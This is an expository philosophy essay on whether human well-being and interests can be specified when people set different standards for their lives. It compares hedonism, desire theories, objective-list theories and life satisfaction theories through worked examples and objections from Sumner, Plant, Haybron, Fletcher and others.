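# Can human interests be specified when people demand different things of life?

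## What it means to demand more or less of life

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and a person's interests are whatever raises it. Parents, doctors, governments and welfare economists have to judge other people's interests. They usually start either from things an outsider can check, such as income and health, or from what people report about their own lives, and the two can conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same income, health and kind of work, and equally good friendships. In a survey, they rate their satisfaction with life overall from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Ana answers 5 and Ben answers 8.

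Someone who knows them both would probably explain the gap by saying that Ana is more demanding. That could be true for at least four reasons, and it matters a good deal which one applies.

### Four things "more demanding" can mean

People may have different preference orderings, that is, different rankings of possible lives from worse to better. For example, two sisters work in the same office. One would leave tomorrow for a badly paid place in a touring orchestra, and the other would turn it down. The would-be musician looks demanding because the life she ranks highest is not the one she has.

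Or Ana may rank lives as Ben does but ask for more before she counts one as good enough. Suppose two friends finish a marathon in four hours and ten minutes. Both think a faster time is better, but only the first is pleased, because the second had trained to break four hours and the first just to finish. The second runner has the higher aspiration level, which is the level at which a person counts her life, or a part of it, as good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) says that a person's values may do very little to settle where she should set this bar, so with the same values she might reasonably be satisfied with a two or hold out for a nine.

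Ana may also be no less satisfied than Ben and merely stricter with numbers. Two teachers can admire an essay equally, but one gives it eight out of ten and the other gives it six because she has never given anybody more than seven. Whole countries may differ in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the French might report less happiness than Americans only because they tend to describe things less cheerfully.

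Finally, Ana may need more resources than Ben to reach the same condition. Suppose two neighbours live in identical flats. One is comfortable at 18 degrees, but the other has poor circulation and needs 23, so she pays more for the same comfort. When the extra cost comes from a taste or an ambition, philosophers call it an expensive taste. The standard example is someone who needs fine wine to get the enjoyment others get from beer. If Ana needs more resources than Ben, she is worse off than he is on the same income, and the outside measures that made them look equal are incomplete.

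A single person can be demanding in all four ways at once. They enter at different points on the way from a life to a survey answer, though, and three welfare economists, Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008), in *What good is happiness?*, offer a small model that helps to keep them apart:

σᵢ = σ(fᵢ, Rᵢ, Aᵢ)

Sᵢ = S(σᵢ, dᵢ)

In the first line, fᵢ describes person i's life in every dimension that matters, including how it feels; Rᵢ is her preference ordering over such lives; and Aᵢ is whatever sets her frame of reference, such as her own past and the people she compares herself with. Together they determine how satisfied she is, σᵢ. In the second line, her answer, Sᵢ, depends on her satisfaction and on a disturbance, dᵢ, which covers influences such as the mood of the day, too little time to think, or a feeling that one ought to sound cheerful. The sisters differ in R and the runners in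 A. Strict scoring belongs in the second line, although Fleurbaey and his co-authors have in mind mostly passing influences there, and a lifelong habit of marking low lasts longer. The need for extra resources enters before both lines, in the step from income to f.

Two people's answers can differ because they have different aspirations or because they start from different numbers, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. Suppose Ana and Ben both have 70 per cent of what they value, and each answers by subtracting their aspiration level from 70 and adding a fifth of the result to 6. If Ana aspires to 75 and Ben to 60, Ana answers 5 and Ben answers 8. If they both aspire to 65 instead, they are equally satisfied, but they still answer 5 and 8 if Ana starts from 4 and Ben from 7.

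In the model, one person's satisfaction and ranking can also move in opposite directions. For example, an engineer might win a promotion she had wanted for years, start comparing herself with directors, and become less satisfied, even though she still ranks her new life above her old one. Fleurbaey and colleagues grant that aspirations may not often rise by more than a person's life improves, but the possibility shows that "I prefer this life" and "I am more satisfied with this life" are different claims.

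### Well-being and the main theories of it

Whether Ana's 5 means that her life is going worse than Ben's depends on what well-being is. Philosophers use the phrase "good for" to distinguish well-being from other kinds of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. A life that goes well for someone also isn't the same as an admirable life. The philosopher Chris Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, imagines a student who gives up meat on moral grounds and then enjoys her meals less, drifts from her friends and loses some of her health. If morality did require the change, her life is morally better but worse for her.

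A theory of well-being is an account of what is good for people in itself, rather than only for its results. A dental check-up does nothing for a person with no teeth, which suggests that check-ups are good only for their results, as money is. There are three standard families of theory, and life satisfaction theories are often added as a fourth.

Hedonism holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, measured pleasures by how intense they are and how long they last. The usual objection comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in, and they take their refusal to show that more than experience matters. For a hedonist, Ana is worse off than Ben only if her days feel worse. They may well feel worse if her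 disappointment stays with her from day to day. But she could also spend her days pleasantly and still tell a surveyor that her life doesn't amount to much.

On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Standard versions require that the world actually be as she wants it, not just that she believe it is. Welfare economists adopted this idea because choices are easier to observe than pleasures. Simple versions count whatever a person wants at the moment, so they implausibly imply that shooting himself would be good for an angry teenager who wants to do it to spite his mother. More careful versions count desires about the whole of one's life, or the desires one would have if one knew the facts. Ana's case depends on whether her high aspiration level is itself a desire. If she wants a better life than the one she has and Ben doesn't, she has an unfulfilled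 desire that he lacks. If both of them rank better lives above their own and Ana merely declines to call hers good enough, a desire theorist could reasonably judge them equally well off.

Objective list theories hold that several things are good for people, at least some of them regardless of anyone's attitude. The philosopher James Griffin's list is roughly accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. Perfectionism, a related theory that goes back to Aristotle, lists only the development of human capacities. Ana and Ben are equal in most of the goods on such lists, so by these theories they are about equally well off, and the gap between the 5 and the 8 matters only where it reflects a difference in enjoyment.

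Life satisfaction theories make a person's well-being depend on her overall judgement of her life. The philosopher L. W. Sumner defends the leading version, which requires this judgement to be informed and really her own. On this view, Ana is worse off than Ben simply because she judges her life less favourably, provided that the numbers accurately reflect their judgements. Critics doubt that such judgements are firm enough to settle how well a life is going.

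### Three senses of "subjective"

"Subjective" has several meanings, and people switch between them, so the large differences between Ana and Ben don't make it obvious that well-being is subjective.

Philosophers who call a theory of well-being subjective usually mean that what is good for a person depends on her attitudes. In Heathwood's more precise version, something is good in itself for a person if and only if she has the right sort of favourable attitude towards it, or it involves her having such an attitude towards something. In either case, the object of the attitude must be real or she must believe it is. A theory is objective if it recognises any good that does not fit this description. Heathwood describes Ira, a contented man who kept up friendships through his twenties because he had been told to, enjoyed none of them, got nothing else he wanted from them, and was glad when they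 lapsed. Heathwood thinks the friendships did Ira no good, and concludes that things like friendship are good for us because we want and enjoy them. Objectivists think instead that we want friends because it is good to have them.

"Subjective" can also mean "in the mind," as pleasure is and a friend's loyalty isn't. This is a separate matter from whether what is good for a person depends on her attitudes. On the standard desire theory, if a mother wants her son to be safe, her well-being depends on whether he is. The theory bases her well-being on her desires, but much of what it counts as good for her, like her son's safety, is outside her mind. Hedonism puts all of well-being in the mind, but whether it makes well-being depend on attitudes depends on what pleasure is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if pleasure is just any experience that a person wants to continue,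 hedonism and desire theories become hard to tell apart.

And sometimes people mean only that the thing varies from person to person. The right dose of insulin varies too, and nobody thinks that makes it a matter of opinion. An objective theory of well-being can allow for as much variation as the facts about people require. In *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, the philosopher Neera Badhwar defends an objective theory on which well-being is happiness in a worthwhile life, and she insists that any defensible theory must take account of differences in taste, talent and ability. A carpenter and a violinist may need quite different lives, and one account of what makes a life worthwhile can explain both needs. So if Ana needs something that Ben can do without, that alone doesn't show that her attitudes decide what is good for her.

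An essay from the Happier Lives Institute, which researches how to raise happiness, uses "subjectivist" more narrowly, only for theories in which the person herself decides what makes her life go well. Hedonism and most desire theories are objectivist by that definition, since nobody can decide that her own pain doesn't count.

### The sceptical argument

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to state the worry that Ana and Ben raise as an argument.

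1. Ana and Ben lead equally good lives by every outside measure, and they reach unequal verdicts on them.
2. The verdicts differ because Ana and Ben hold their lives to different standards.
3. No standard is privileged: nothing makes Ana's, Ben's or an outsider's the correct one.
4. So nobody can specify objectively what is in Ana's or Ben's interest.

The first premise describes the case. The second requires that the gap come from how Ana and Ben rank lives or how high they set their standards, rather than from Ana scoring strictly or her money buying her less comfort.

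The argument depends mostly on its third premise. That premise draws support partly from the idea that a person's values don't determine how much is enough, and partly from how easily her standard changes when her life does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is highly satisfied with her life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion, without being mistaken on either occasion. If she can't say which of her own standards is right, an outsider seems badly placed to say. Sumner similarly asks who is to decide what is good for a person if her own point of view doesn't settle it. Badhwar quotes his mocking list of candidates, which includes an enlightened elite and philosopher kings.

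The sceptic reaches the conclusion by assuming that specifying someone's interests always means judging her life by some standard of what one should demand from it. If every such standard merely reflects what some particular person demands, then so does every specification of interests.

But "cannot specify objectively" could mean three quite different things. Suppose a city wants to give its one free place on a retraining course to whichever of the two is doing worse.

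On the strongest reading, there is no fact about whether Ana is doing worse than Ben, just as there is no fact about which of two houses is on the left until we say where we are standing. Both lives fall short by Ana's standard and are fine by Ben's, and once the city knows this, it has nothing further to find out. The same applies to Ana alone. Whether the course would be worth her evenings depends on a standard, and she could have held a different one.

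A more modest sceptic accepts that there is a fact about who is better off but denies that people's reports can reveal it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two countries, one satisfied because its citizens would put up with anything short of agony, the other dissatisfied because its citizens demand much more. The dissatisfied citizens could still be better off relative to what they care about. That possibility makes sense only if there is a fact about who is better off, so the example challenges only the use of satisfaction as evidence. A city that took this view would stop relying on the 5 and the 8 and look for better information about Ana and Ben.

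The remaining reading is moral: there is a fact about what is good for Ana and Ben, and perhaps somebody knows it, but nobody may impose it on them. This is an objection to paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choices for her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, and that a person could hold a thoroughly elitist view of the good life while strictly opposing interference in anyone else's. Badhwar makes the same separation from the objectivist's side, arguing that only an ethical theory can require us to promote other people's well-being, and that a sensible one will discourage meddling. The city's careers adviser might correctly believe that Ben is settling for too little and still have no right to enrol him on a course he doesn't want.

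## Letting each person's own verdict decide

If the careers adviser may not impose a standard on Ben, the adviser can use Ben's own. The simplest way to respect people's differing demands is to say that a person's life is going as well as that person judges it to be. If Ana and Ben use numbers in the same way, the 5 and the 8 then measure how well their lives are going, and nobody has to decide whether Ana asks too much of life or Ben too little.

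This also answers the sceptic, who claimed that no standard is privileged. On this view, each person's standard is privileged for her own life but not for anyone else's. The adviser can be wrong about what is good for Ana, and he finds out by asking her.

The moral philosopher Peter Railton gave a much-quoted reason for thinking this way in 1986. He argued that whatever is good for a person must be able to engage him, and called any other view of a person's good "intolerably alienated". If chess bores Ben, and would still bore him however much he learned about it, it is hard to believe that his life would be better with chess in it. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, the philosopher Michael Plant adds the case of an artist who is poor and miserable and whose work galleries keep rejecting. She would be happier as an accountant, but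 she firmly judges that her life goes better if she keeps painting. Plant finds it puzzling to insist that accountancy would be better for her, although he ultimately rejects the view that her case supports.

Both reasons support less than they seem to. Railton required only that a person's good be something she would find attractive if she were rational and aware of the facts, and friendship may pass that test for someone who gives it no weight at present. The artist is a problem for hedonists, who have to recommend accountancy, but an objective list theorist can support her decision to keep painting on the grounds that accomplishment and autonomy are good for her. That leaves a more general reluctance to contradict people about their own good, which the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins describes as a commitment to the authority of the individual's evaluative perspective. But she points out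 that any plausible theory has to overrule some of a person's attitudes, since people can be uninformed or irrational.

### Sumner's two conditions

Sumner's theory in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) overrules as few of people's verdicts on their own lives as possible. On his account, a person's life goes well when she endorses its conditions, or experiences them as fulfilling, and this satisfaction is authentic, which requires it to be informed and autonomous. Petersen's *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (2008) reconstructs these two requirements and the reasons for them.

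The information condition deals with cases like that of a businessman who is content at the end of his life. He believes that his family loves him, his neighbours respect him and his firm is sound. In fact his wife has cheated on him, his children are nice to him so that they can borrow the car, his neighbours want his donations, and his partner is embezzling from the firm. For Sumner, a person's verdict counts only if it doesn't rest on false beliefs about parts of her life that clearly matter to her. She knows enough when nothing more she could learn would change her verdict. If the businessman found out the truth, he might call those years a farce, or he might say they had been great anyway. Sumner thinks neither reaction would be more correct than the other, and that whichever he had would settle how well off he had been.

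The autonomy condition requires the verdict to be the person's own. Satisfaction that results from indoctrination, coercion or exploitation doesn't count. Sumner is thinking especially of people whose hardships have taught them to expect very little. He discounts their satisfaction because they never had the chance to form their own values, not because they value the wrong things.

Neither condition limits how much or how little a person may ask of life. If Ben is satisfied only because he wrongly believes his pension is safe, his 8 doesn't count. But if he knows the facts and nobody has manipulated him, his 8 counts, even if he would have been satisfied with half as much. The same conditions apply to Ana's 5.

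Petersen argues that the information condition goes wrong when a false belief makes someone miserable. A man points a toy gun at a woman, says he will kill her when he has counted to ten, counts, and walks away. She would not have been terrified if she had known the gun was a toy, so by Sumner's condition her terror did not make her worse off at the time. Sumner could reply that once she learned the truth she would still call those ten seconds dreadful, and that this informed verdict is the one that counts.

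But the reply relies on later verdicts, and Petersen objects that Sumner doesn't make clear which later verdict has authority. This matters when a person's demands change. Plant describes someone who was very satisfied with his life as a hard-partying student but decides, in a puritanical old age, that it was going badly for him. Plant considers it an attraction of the view that people can revise their verdicts in this way. But the old man may have learned nothing new about the parties and only changed what he asks of a life. If his demands changed back, he would presumably return to his first opinion. In that case, Sumner's conditions don't help to choose between the verdicts, because the man was informed and autonomous each time.

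### What demands do in a desire theory

Desire theorists also let a person's attitudes decide, but they can take her wants one at a time instead of asking for a verdict on the whole. In a simple version, well-being is a sum:

W = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Here s is the strength of each desire, and f is 1 if the person gets what she wants and −1 if she doesn't, with values in between for partial success. Suppose Ana and Ben both want interesting work, with strength 4, and close friends, with strength 5, and both have them. Ana also wants to publish a novel, with strength 6, but hasn't. Ben's total is 9 and Ana's is 3. If a publisher accepts the novel, her total rises to 15. Because of her extra desire, Ana can do much worse than Ben or much better.

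This result depends on how the theorist treats unmet desires. If they add nothing, Ana scores 9, the same as Ben, and wanting more can never make her worse off. If well-being is the share of a person's desires that are fulfilled, weighted by strength, Ana scores 9 out of 15, or 0.6, and Ben scores 1. On that measure, even publishing a novel would only bring her level with Ben.

Derek Parfit raises another objection to adding up desires in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug, after which she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire isn't unpleasant in itself, but it becomes very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. She has a lifetime's supply, so she always satisfies it, and the injections give her neither pleasure nor pain. Hardly anyone believes that her life has improved enormously, but the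 summing theory implies that it has, because each morning adds another strong desire and its fulfilment.

Parfit's remedy is to count only what he calls global desires, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. When the addict thinks about her life as a whole, she doesn't want to be an addict, so on the global theory the drug has made her worse off. The distinction is useful for demanding people too. Ana may be glad of her literary ambition, while another writer might see her own perfectionism as an affliction and wish she could be content with ordinary work. A global theorist can set aside the second writer's demands, like the addict's craving, without dismissing Ana's.

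In the online discussion of *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, one commenter suggests a more drastic solution, that creating a desire and then satisfying it doesn't make a person better off at all. This resolves the addiction case, but it also implies that publishing the novel would only spare Ana the harm of wanting to and failing. As far as desires go, nobody could ever gain from being demanding.

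Plant thinks the global desire theory and the life satisfaction theory are the same theory. He asks how anyone could judge her life as a whole except by comparing it with how she wants it to go. His view is plausible if her verdict is a judgment of how close her life comes to what she wants. But two people could want the same kind of life, come equally close to it, and still disagree about whether that is close enough. They would have the same global desires but different levels of satisfaction.

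### Asking less

On any of these views except the one on which unmet desires cost nothing, a person could apparently improve her life by wanting less. William James put this possibility into a formula in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890):

self-esteem = success ÷ pretensions

James used "pretensions" to mean what a person sets out to be or do. If a person has success of 6 and pretensions of 10, the ratio is 0.6. Raising her success to 10 or cutting her pretensions to 6 would bring it to 1. James thought giving up a pretension could be as great a relief as fulfilling it. He wrote that he had staked everything on being a psychologist and was mortified if others knew much more psychology than he did, but was content to know no Greek.

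James's formula is sensible enough as a claim about self-esteem, which was his subject, but it is much less convincing as a measure of well-being. By that measure, someone who abandons four-tenths of her ambitions gains exactly as much as someone who achieves them. Abandoning more would raise the ratio above 1. With success still at 6, pretensions of 3 give a ratio of 2, and pretensions of 0.1 give 60.

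Ancient philosophers also advised people to want less, but they did not think contentment was good simply because people felt or declared it. Epicurus taught that to make a young man called Pythocles rich, one should reduce his desires instead of giving him more money. He divided desires into natural and necessary ones, such as the desire for food when hungry; natural but unnecessary ones, such as the desire for elaborate food; and empty ones, such as the desire for fame. He held that the greatest pleasure is to be free from bodily pain and mental disturbance. Necessary desires are easy to satisfy and empty ones have no limit, so someone who keeps to the necessary ones can reach this condition. If she then says that her life is going well, she is right, because she is free from pain and worry.

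The Stoic Epictetus advised his students to wish for things to happen as they do happen. The Stoics believed that virtue is the only good, and that health, money and reputation are at most worth preferring. In their view, someone who stops demanding these things has corrected a mistake about what is good, and is freed from the fear and grief it caused. They still demanded a perfect character, though they admitted that almost nobody had ever had one.

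If Epicurus told Ana to forget the novel, his reason would be that wanting it disturbs her. The Stoics' reason would be that publication isn't a good. If they are wrong, she may be giving up something worth having. But someone who thinks Ana's verdict settles the matter can't say she would be giving up anything, as long as she ends up equally satisfied.

### Plant's automaximisation objection

Plant pushes this to its limit with what he calls the automaximisation objection. In steps, it runs as follows.

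1. A person's life goes exactly as well as she judges it to be going.
2. She can decide to judge that it is going as well as a life possibly could.
3. If she does, it is going as well as a life possibly could, though nothing else about it has changed.
4. But merely deciding that one's life is going excellently does not make it go excellently.
5. So the first claim is false.

Sumner would presumably object that such a verdict is not authentic. Plant replies by distinguishing conditions on how a person reaches her verdict from conditions on what she may base it on. Sumner's conditions are of the first kind, and Plant thinks she can satisfy them easily. She might decide that her life is going maximally well because Paris is the capital of France. She is informed, since Paris is the capital, and autonomous, since nobody manipulated her, and she hasn't contradicted herself. To disqualify her verdict,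 Sumner would have to say that the capital of France is the wrong sort of thing to make a life go well, and then she would no longer be the authority on what makes her life go well.

Replying that real people won't behave like this doesn't help because, as Plant points out, a theory of well-being has to be right in theory, and some people will behave this way anyway. He reports that he has judged his own life to be going maximally well, in case the view is true. He adds that if governments accepted the view, encouraging everyone to think their lives were already perfect would be a more direct way to improve lives than making people richer or healthier.

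Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, accepts that a person who decided that her life was going wonderfully might be a little better off, because the thought might cheer her up. But then she is better off because she is happier, as a hedonist would say, and only to that extent.

The published version of the argument, Plant's *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (2026), emphasizes how easily verdicts can change. Someone decides one day that all that matters to him is having studied some philosophy, which he has, and concludes that his life could not be going better. The next day he decides that all that matters is being King of England, which he isn't, and concludes that his life could not be going worse. If his verdicts settle the matter, he has dropped from the highest possible well-being to the lowest overnight, though only his opinion has changed.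 Plant calls this whimsicality and treats well-being at will as one consequence of it. He thinks that hedonists and objective list theorists escape the problem, since nobody becomes happy or acquires friends just by deciding that she is happy or has friends.

The published paper's second objection concerns infants and most animals, who can't judge their lives as a whole. Sumner wants to include them, and says that for them it is enough to experience life as agreeable or disagreeable. Plant replies that if pain is bad for a dog that has no opinion about its life, it is hard to see why pain should be bad for an adult only if the adult judges it to be. This is a strong point against letting verdicts decide everything. A baby with an earache makes no demands of life in Ana's sense, but it is clearly in the baby's interest for the pain to stop.

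### Can anyone simply decide?

The best reply to automaximisation is to deny its second step. A commenter on *Life satisfaction and its discontents* did so, telling Plant that he could choose to say his life was going maximally well, but probably could not choose to believe it. People do not choose many of their desires, and they may not choose their desires about life as a whole either.

Plant answered with the addiction case. He said that counting only global desires was attractive because it lets a person choose which of her desires count. Without that choice, he argued, the drug would be good for her once she was addicted. But the addict doesn't need to choose which desires count, because when she reflects, she finds that she doesn't want to live like this. She couldn't decide otherwise just because it would be convenient.

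The published paper considers a version of the reply that requires a verdict to be sincere. Plant objects that someone might sincerely make her verdict depend entirely on what the capital of France is, and her life would seem no better for it. He also describes a gay man from a deeply religious family who wishes he could stop believing that his actions are wrong, but can't. Plant argues that if deep beliefs of this kind have authority, the man isn't really in charge of his own well-being. If his more reflective opinions have authority instead, he can once again decide that anything he likes makes his life go well.

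This is a hard case, but the argument treats authority as the same thing as control. Ana is the authority on whether coffee tastes bitter to her, but she can't make it taste sweet by deciding that it does. Similarly, a subjectivist can hold that a person's considered verdict settles how her life is going, and that she reaches it by thinking about what she cares about. The religious man's considered verdict may be that he is living well but still feels a fear he no longer believes is warranted. A subjectivist probably has to accept the verdict of a person who, after full reflection, really does care only about the capital of France. But she would be a very strange person, and most people's intuitions about her may not be good evidence.

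Demands can still change slowly. Through years of practice, or in principle through an operation on her brain, Ana might come to ask less of life and sincerely answer 8. On the verdict view, she would then have gained as much as if she had kept her ambition, published the novel and answered 8 for that reason. She might well be better off for being at peace, but it is much harder to believe that the two outcomes must be equally good for her.

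### Haybron's objections

Daniel Haybron, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on happiness, raises doubts that apply even to verdicts that are perfectly sincere.

Haybron first argues that a person's verdict on her own life is partly arbitrary. People care about many things that have no common measure, and their values often don't settle how to weigh those things against each other. Suppose Ana's career has flourished over the past ten years, but her brother has stopped speaking to her. Her values may not determine how much career success would make up for the estrangement. Haybron thinks a person looking back on the same ups and downs could just as reasonably rate her life a four as a seven.

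Haybron also argues that satisfaction is the wrong measure. To be satisfied with a life is to find it good enough, and a person can do that without thinking it very good. Her aspiration level determines what counts as good enough, and her values may leave her free to set that level almost anywhere.

Because there is so much room, people can reasonably let other considerations decide, including moral ones. One person may think she ought to be grateful for what she has, and another that she ought not to be complacent. Haybron describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than he was before the diagnosis, because he has come to care more about gratitude and fortitude. He doesn't believe he is better off, and he may even think he is doing badly but be grateful that his life isn't worse. If Ana thinks contentment is a kind of laziness, her 5 may likewise reflect how she thinks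 people ought to regard their lives, and be little evidence of how hers is going.

Plant defends the life satisfaction theory against the first two objections, because he wants to reject it for better reasons. He thinks arbitrariness is no problem for a subjectivist, since if people are the authorities on their own lives, they can add up the good and bad however they like. To the objection that being satisfied only means finding life good enough, he replies in the working paper that this is just what the word "satisfied" ordinarily suggests, and that the theory can use a judgement of how well life is going instead. In the published paper, he adds that between 96 and 99 per cent of people asked to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 10 give an answer, so they evidently don't treat it as a pass or a fail, and that people who report more dissatisfaction with their jobs are more likely to leave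 them. He also thinks that, on this theory, someone who called his life satisfactory while believing it was going badly would be contradicting himself.

The survey evidence shows that satisfaction comes in degrees, but not what the degrees measure. A person who answers 7 may be reporting how far her life exceeds what she would settle for. The cancer patient also doesn't seem to contradict himself when he thinks that his life is going badly and that he has reason to be grateful for it, since both could be true. Plant's better defence is to replace satisfaction with a judgement of how well life is going. Then the patient's low opinion of his condition is the verdict that counts, and his gratitude is irrelevant. But a theorist who adopts this defence can't simply read the verdict off an answer about satisfaction. He also can't assume that Ana is worse off than Ben. The two may agree about how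 well each of their lives is going, and Ben may just be easier to satisfy.

Plant's answer on arbitrariness is harder to accept, because his own objection uses it as a premise. If people may add things up however they like, they may also count nothing but the capital of France. A subjectivist who wants to resist automaximisation has to say that a person's verdict must reflect what she cares about, and then Haybron can ask again whether what she cares about is definite enough to yield a verdict. It is probably definite enough to rule out many verdicts. If almost everything that mattered to Ana had gone wrong, she couldn't honestly arrive at 9. But suppose that what she cares about would support any answer from 4 to 7, and what Ben cares about any answer from 6 to 9. Then she could have said 7 and he could have said 6 with equal justification, so their actual answers don't settle which of them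 is doing better.

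## Setting one standard for everyone

We can't tell from Ana's 5 and Ben's 8 which of them is doing better. An objective theory of well-being lets us look at their lives instead of asking them. It gives us one standard for both lives, so how much Ana and Ben ask of life matters only if it changes something that counts under that standard.

Hedonists count only pleasure and pain as good or bad for a person. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, argues that hedonism is an objective list with one item on it, though it may not sound objective because pleasure is in the mind. He imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If the ascetic feels some pleasure anyway, a hedonist has to say it is good for him, whatever he thinks of it.

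For a hedonist, then, Ana's high standards matter only through the disappointment or pleasure they cause. Suppose brooding over her unpublished novel makes her miserable for half an hour a day, at an intensity of 4, and working on it gives her an hour of pleasure at an intensity of 5. Multiplying intensity by time, her ambition gives her 2 units of misery and 5 of pleasure a day. She is better off with it, even if it is also why she answers 5 rather than 8. If she stopped enjoying the work, the hedonist would advise her to give up the novel, however good it was.

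Objective list theorists think an account of well-being based only on pleasure leaves out too much. Fletcher's list has six goods: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, defends another list of six: friendship and other affectionate relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy or freedom, and health.

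The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives a longer list in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Her ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity, which includes safety from violence; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, or the ability to plan one's own life; affiliation with other people; a relationship with other species and nature; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She offers the list as a basis for what governments owe their citizens, not as a complete theory of well-being. The capabilities are opportunities, so someone with plenty of food who chooses to fast still has the capability to be well nourished.

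Perfectionists judge a life only by how well it develops human capacities, such as reasoning. If Ben has a good mind and never uses it, his life is going worse than it could, even if he is content. But a perfectionist may replace Ben's demands with much higher ones. Badhwar points out that Aristotle thought nobody would freely choose a life of manual labour and ranked the philosopher's life highest. A happy carpenter might reasonably suspect that this standard favours philosophers.

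Anyone who sets one standard for everyone has to decide which goods count, how to weigh them against one another, and how much of them is enough. People who demand different things of life can disagree about each of these decisions.

### Which goods count

Fletcher separates theories that list what is good for people from theories that explain why it is good. He contrasts the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, with the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them. The desire theory is only an explanation, so to find out what is good for Ana, we have to find out what she wants. With a list we can skip that step, but we need some way to decide what goes on it.

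The usual method is to imagine two lives that differ only in the good we are testing and ask whether one is better for the person living it. Heathwood tries this with health by imagining Giles, who is in a coma and will die in two days. In one version his body is otherwise perfectly healthy, and in the other he also has a slightly bruised kidney. Heathwood thinks Giles is no better off with the perfect kidney and concludes that health is good only for what it leads to.

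Reichlin puts health on his list. He worries that the usual method relies too heavily on intuition, and proposes that a good belongs on the list if it is "desirable," which requires five things:

1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who have it welcome it, even if they didn't want it before.
3. The satisfaction it gives lasts.
4. People who have it without noticing can come to see that it benefits them.
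5. People miss it badly when they lose it.

Health passes easily, since almost everyone wants it and the sick miss it. Revenge fails because its satisfactions are brief. For the same reason, Reichlin doubts that pleasure belongs on the list.

These conditions are a sensible way to find out what is usually good for people, but they don't show that a thing is good in itself, since money would nearly meet them. Reichlin explains that an illness can harm someone who is unaware of it by reducing her chances of enjoying other things, which is what Heathwood would say. The conditions also refer repeatedly to what most people want and welcome. Reichlin insists that these wants are only evidence of what is good, and don't make it good. But if Ana wants something that most people would find tiresome, the evidence about whether it is good for her comes from people unlike her.

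He also argues that the lists agree more than critics admit, and that friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on all of them, though Fletcher's list leaves out knowledge. Fletcher suggests that when knowledge seems good for someone, the real good may be achieving her goal of learning it or using her mind well. Disagreements of this kind often make little practical difference. A woman who spends years learning Greek to read Homer gains something on either list. Fletcher answers the charge that any list is arbitrary by saying that every theory has to stop explaining somewhere. Hedonists, for example, can't easily say why pleasure is good.

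### Weighing the goods

Economists call the task of combining several goods into one measure the index problem. Suppose Ana could take a year off to finish her novel, but would see much less of her friends. On scales from 0 to 10, the year off would give her 8 for achievement and 4 for friendship, and staying in her job would give her 5 and 8. If achievement has weight w and friendship has the remaining weight, 1 − w, the two options score:

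Writing: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w

Staying: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

Writing is better for Ana if w is more than 4/7, or about 0.57. Two people who agree about the list and every fact of her life could still give her opposite advice if one sets w above 4/7 and the other sets it below.

If the weights are the same for everyone, say 0.5 each, Ana should stay in her job no matter how much more the novel means to her than it would to Ben, which is hard to accept. Fletcher takes no position on the relative importance of his six goods. Reichlin declines to rank his, and allows that people may give them different priorities and that autonomy may be worth less to someone whom decisions make very anxious.

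The weights might differ for either of two reasons. Perhaps achievement is worth more to Ana because she cares about it more. In that case her attitudes partly determine what is good for her after all, and some economists take the weights from each person's own preferences. Or perhaps achievement is worth more to her because of her talents and temperament, as the anxiety example suggests. Then the theory remains objective, but Ana could be wrong about her own weights, and someone would have to work out what they are.

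Sometimes we don't need weights. If Ana could write the novel and keep her friendships at 8, writing it would be better on any weights that count achievement at all. This method can rank some lives objectively, but it can't settle choices that involve real sacrifices, and those are often the ones people want advice about.

Nussbaum restricts trade-offs instead. She holds that each of her ten capabilities has a minimum level, and that a government can't make up for pushing citizens below one minimum by giving them more of another capability. Good hospitals, for example, don't compensate for having no vote. This avoids some of the weighing, but it requires setting a minimum for each capability.

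### How much is enough

Even a complete set of goods and weights only ranks lives from worse to better. It doesn't settle where in that ranking a life becomes good enough, and Ana and Ben may disagree about that. Fletcher mentions that some amount of any one good might be enough for a good life, or that some goods might be necessary however much a person has of the others, but he doesn't choose between these views. Reichlin says that a sufficiently good life doesn't require a lot of every good, but gives no minimum. Nussbaum expects each country to set its own levels through political debate.

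If we set the standard at whatever it takes to make people happy, one level may not be enough for everyone. Mill writes in *Utilitarianism* that "a being of higher faculties requires more to make him happy" and can probably suffer more acutely too. Someone with a trained ear may be bothered by wrong notes in a concert that the rest of the audience enjoys. If Ana has an unusual gift for language, the routine office work that keeps Ben happy may bore her, and she may need a more interesting job to be as happy as he is.

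Mill didn't think this made the gifted worse off. He held that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, because the pleasures of the intellect are better in kind than those of the body. On his view, Ana's life could be better than Ben's even though Ben is more satisfied. But dissatisfaction is not a reliable sign of higher faculties, since a man may be hard to please because he wants a bigger house than his brother's.

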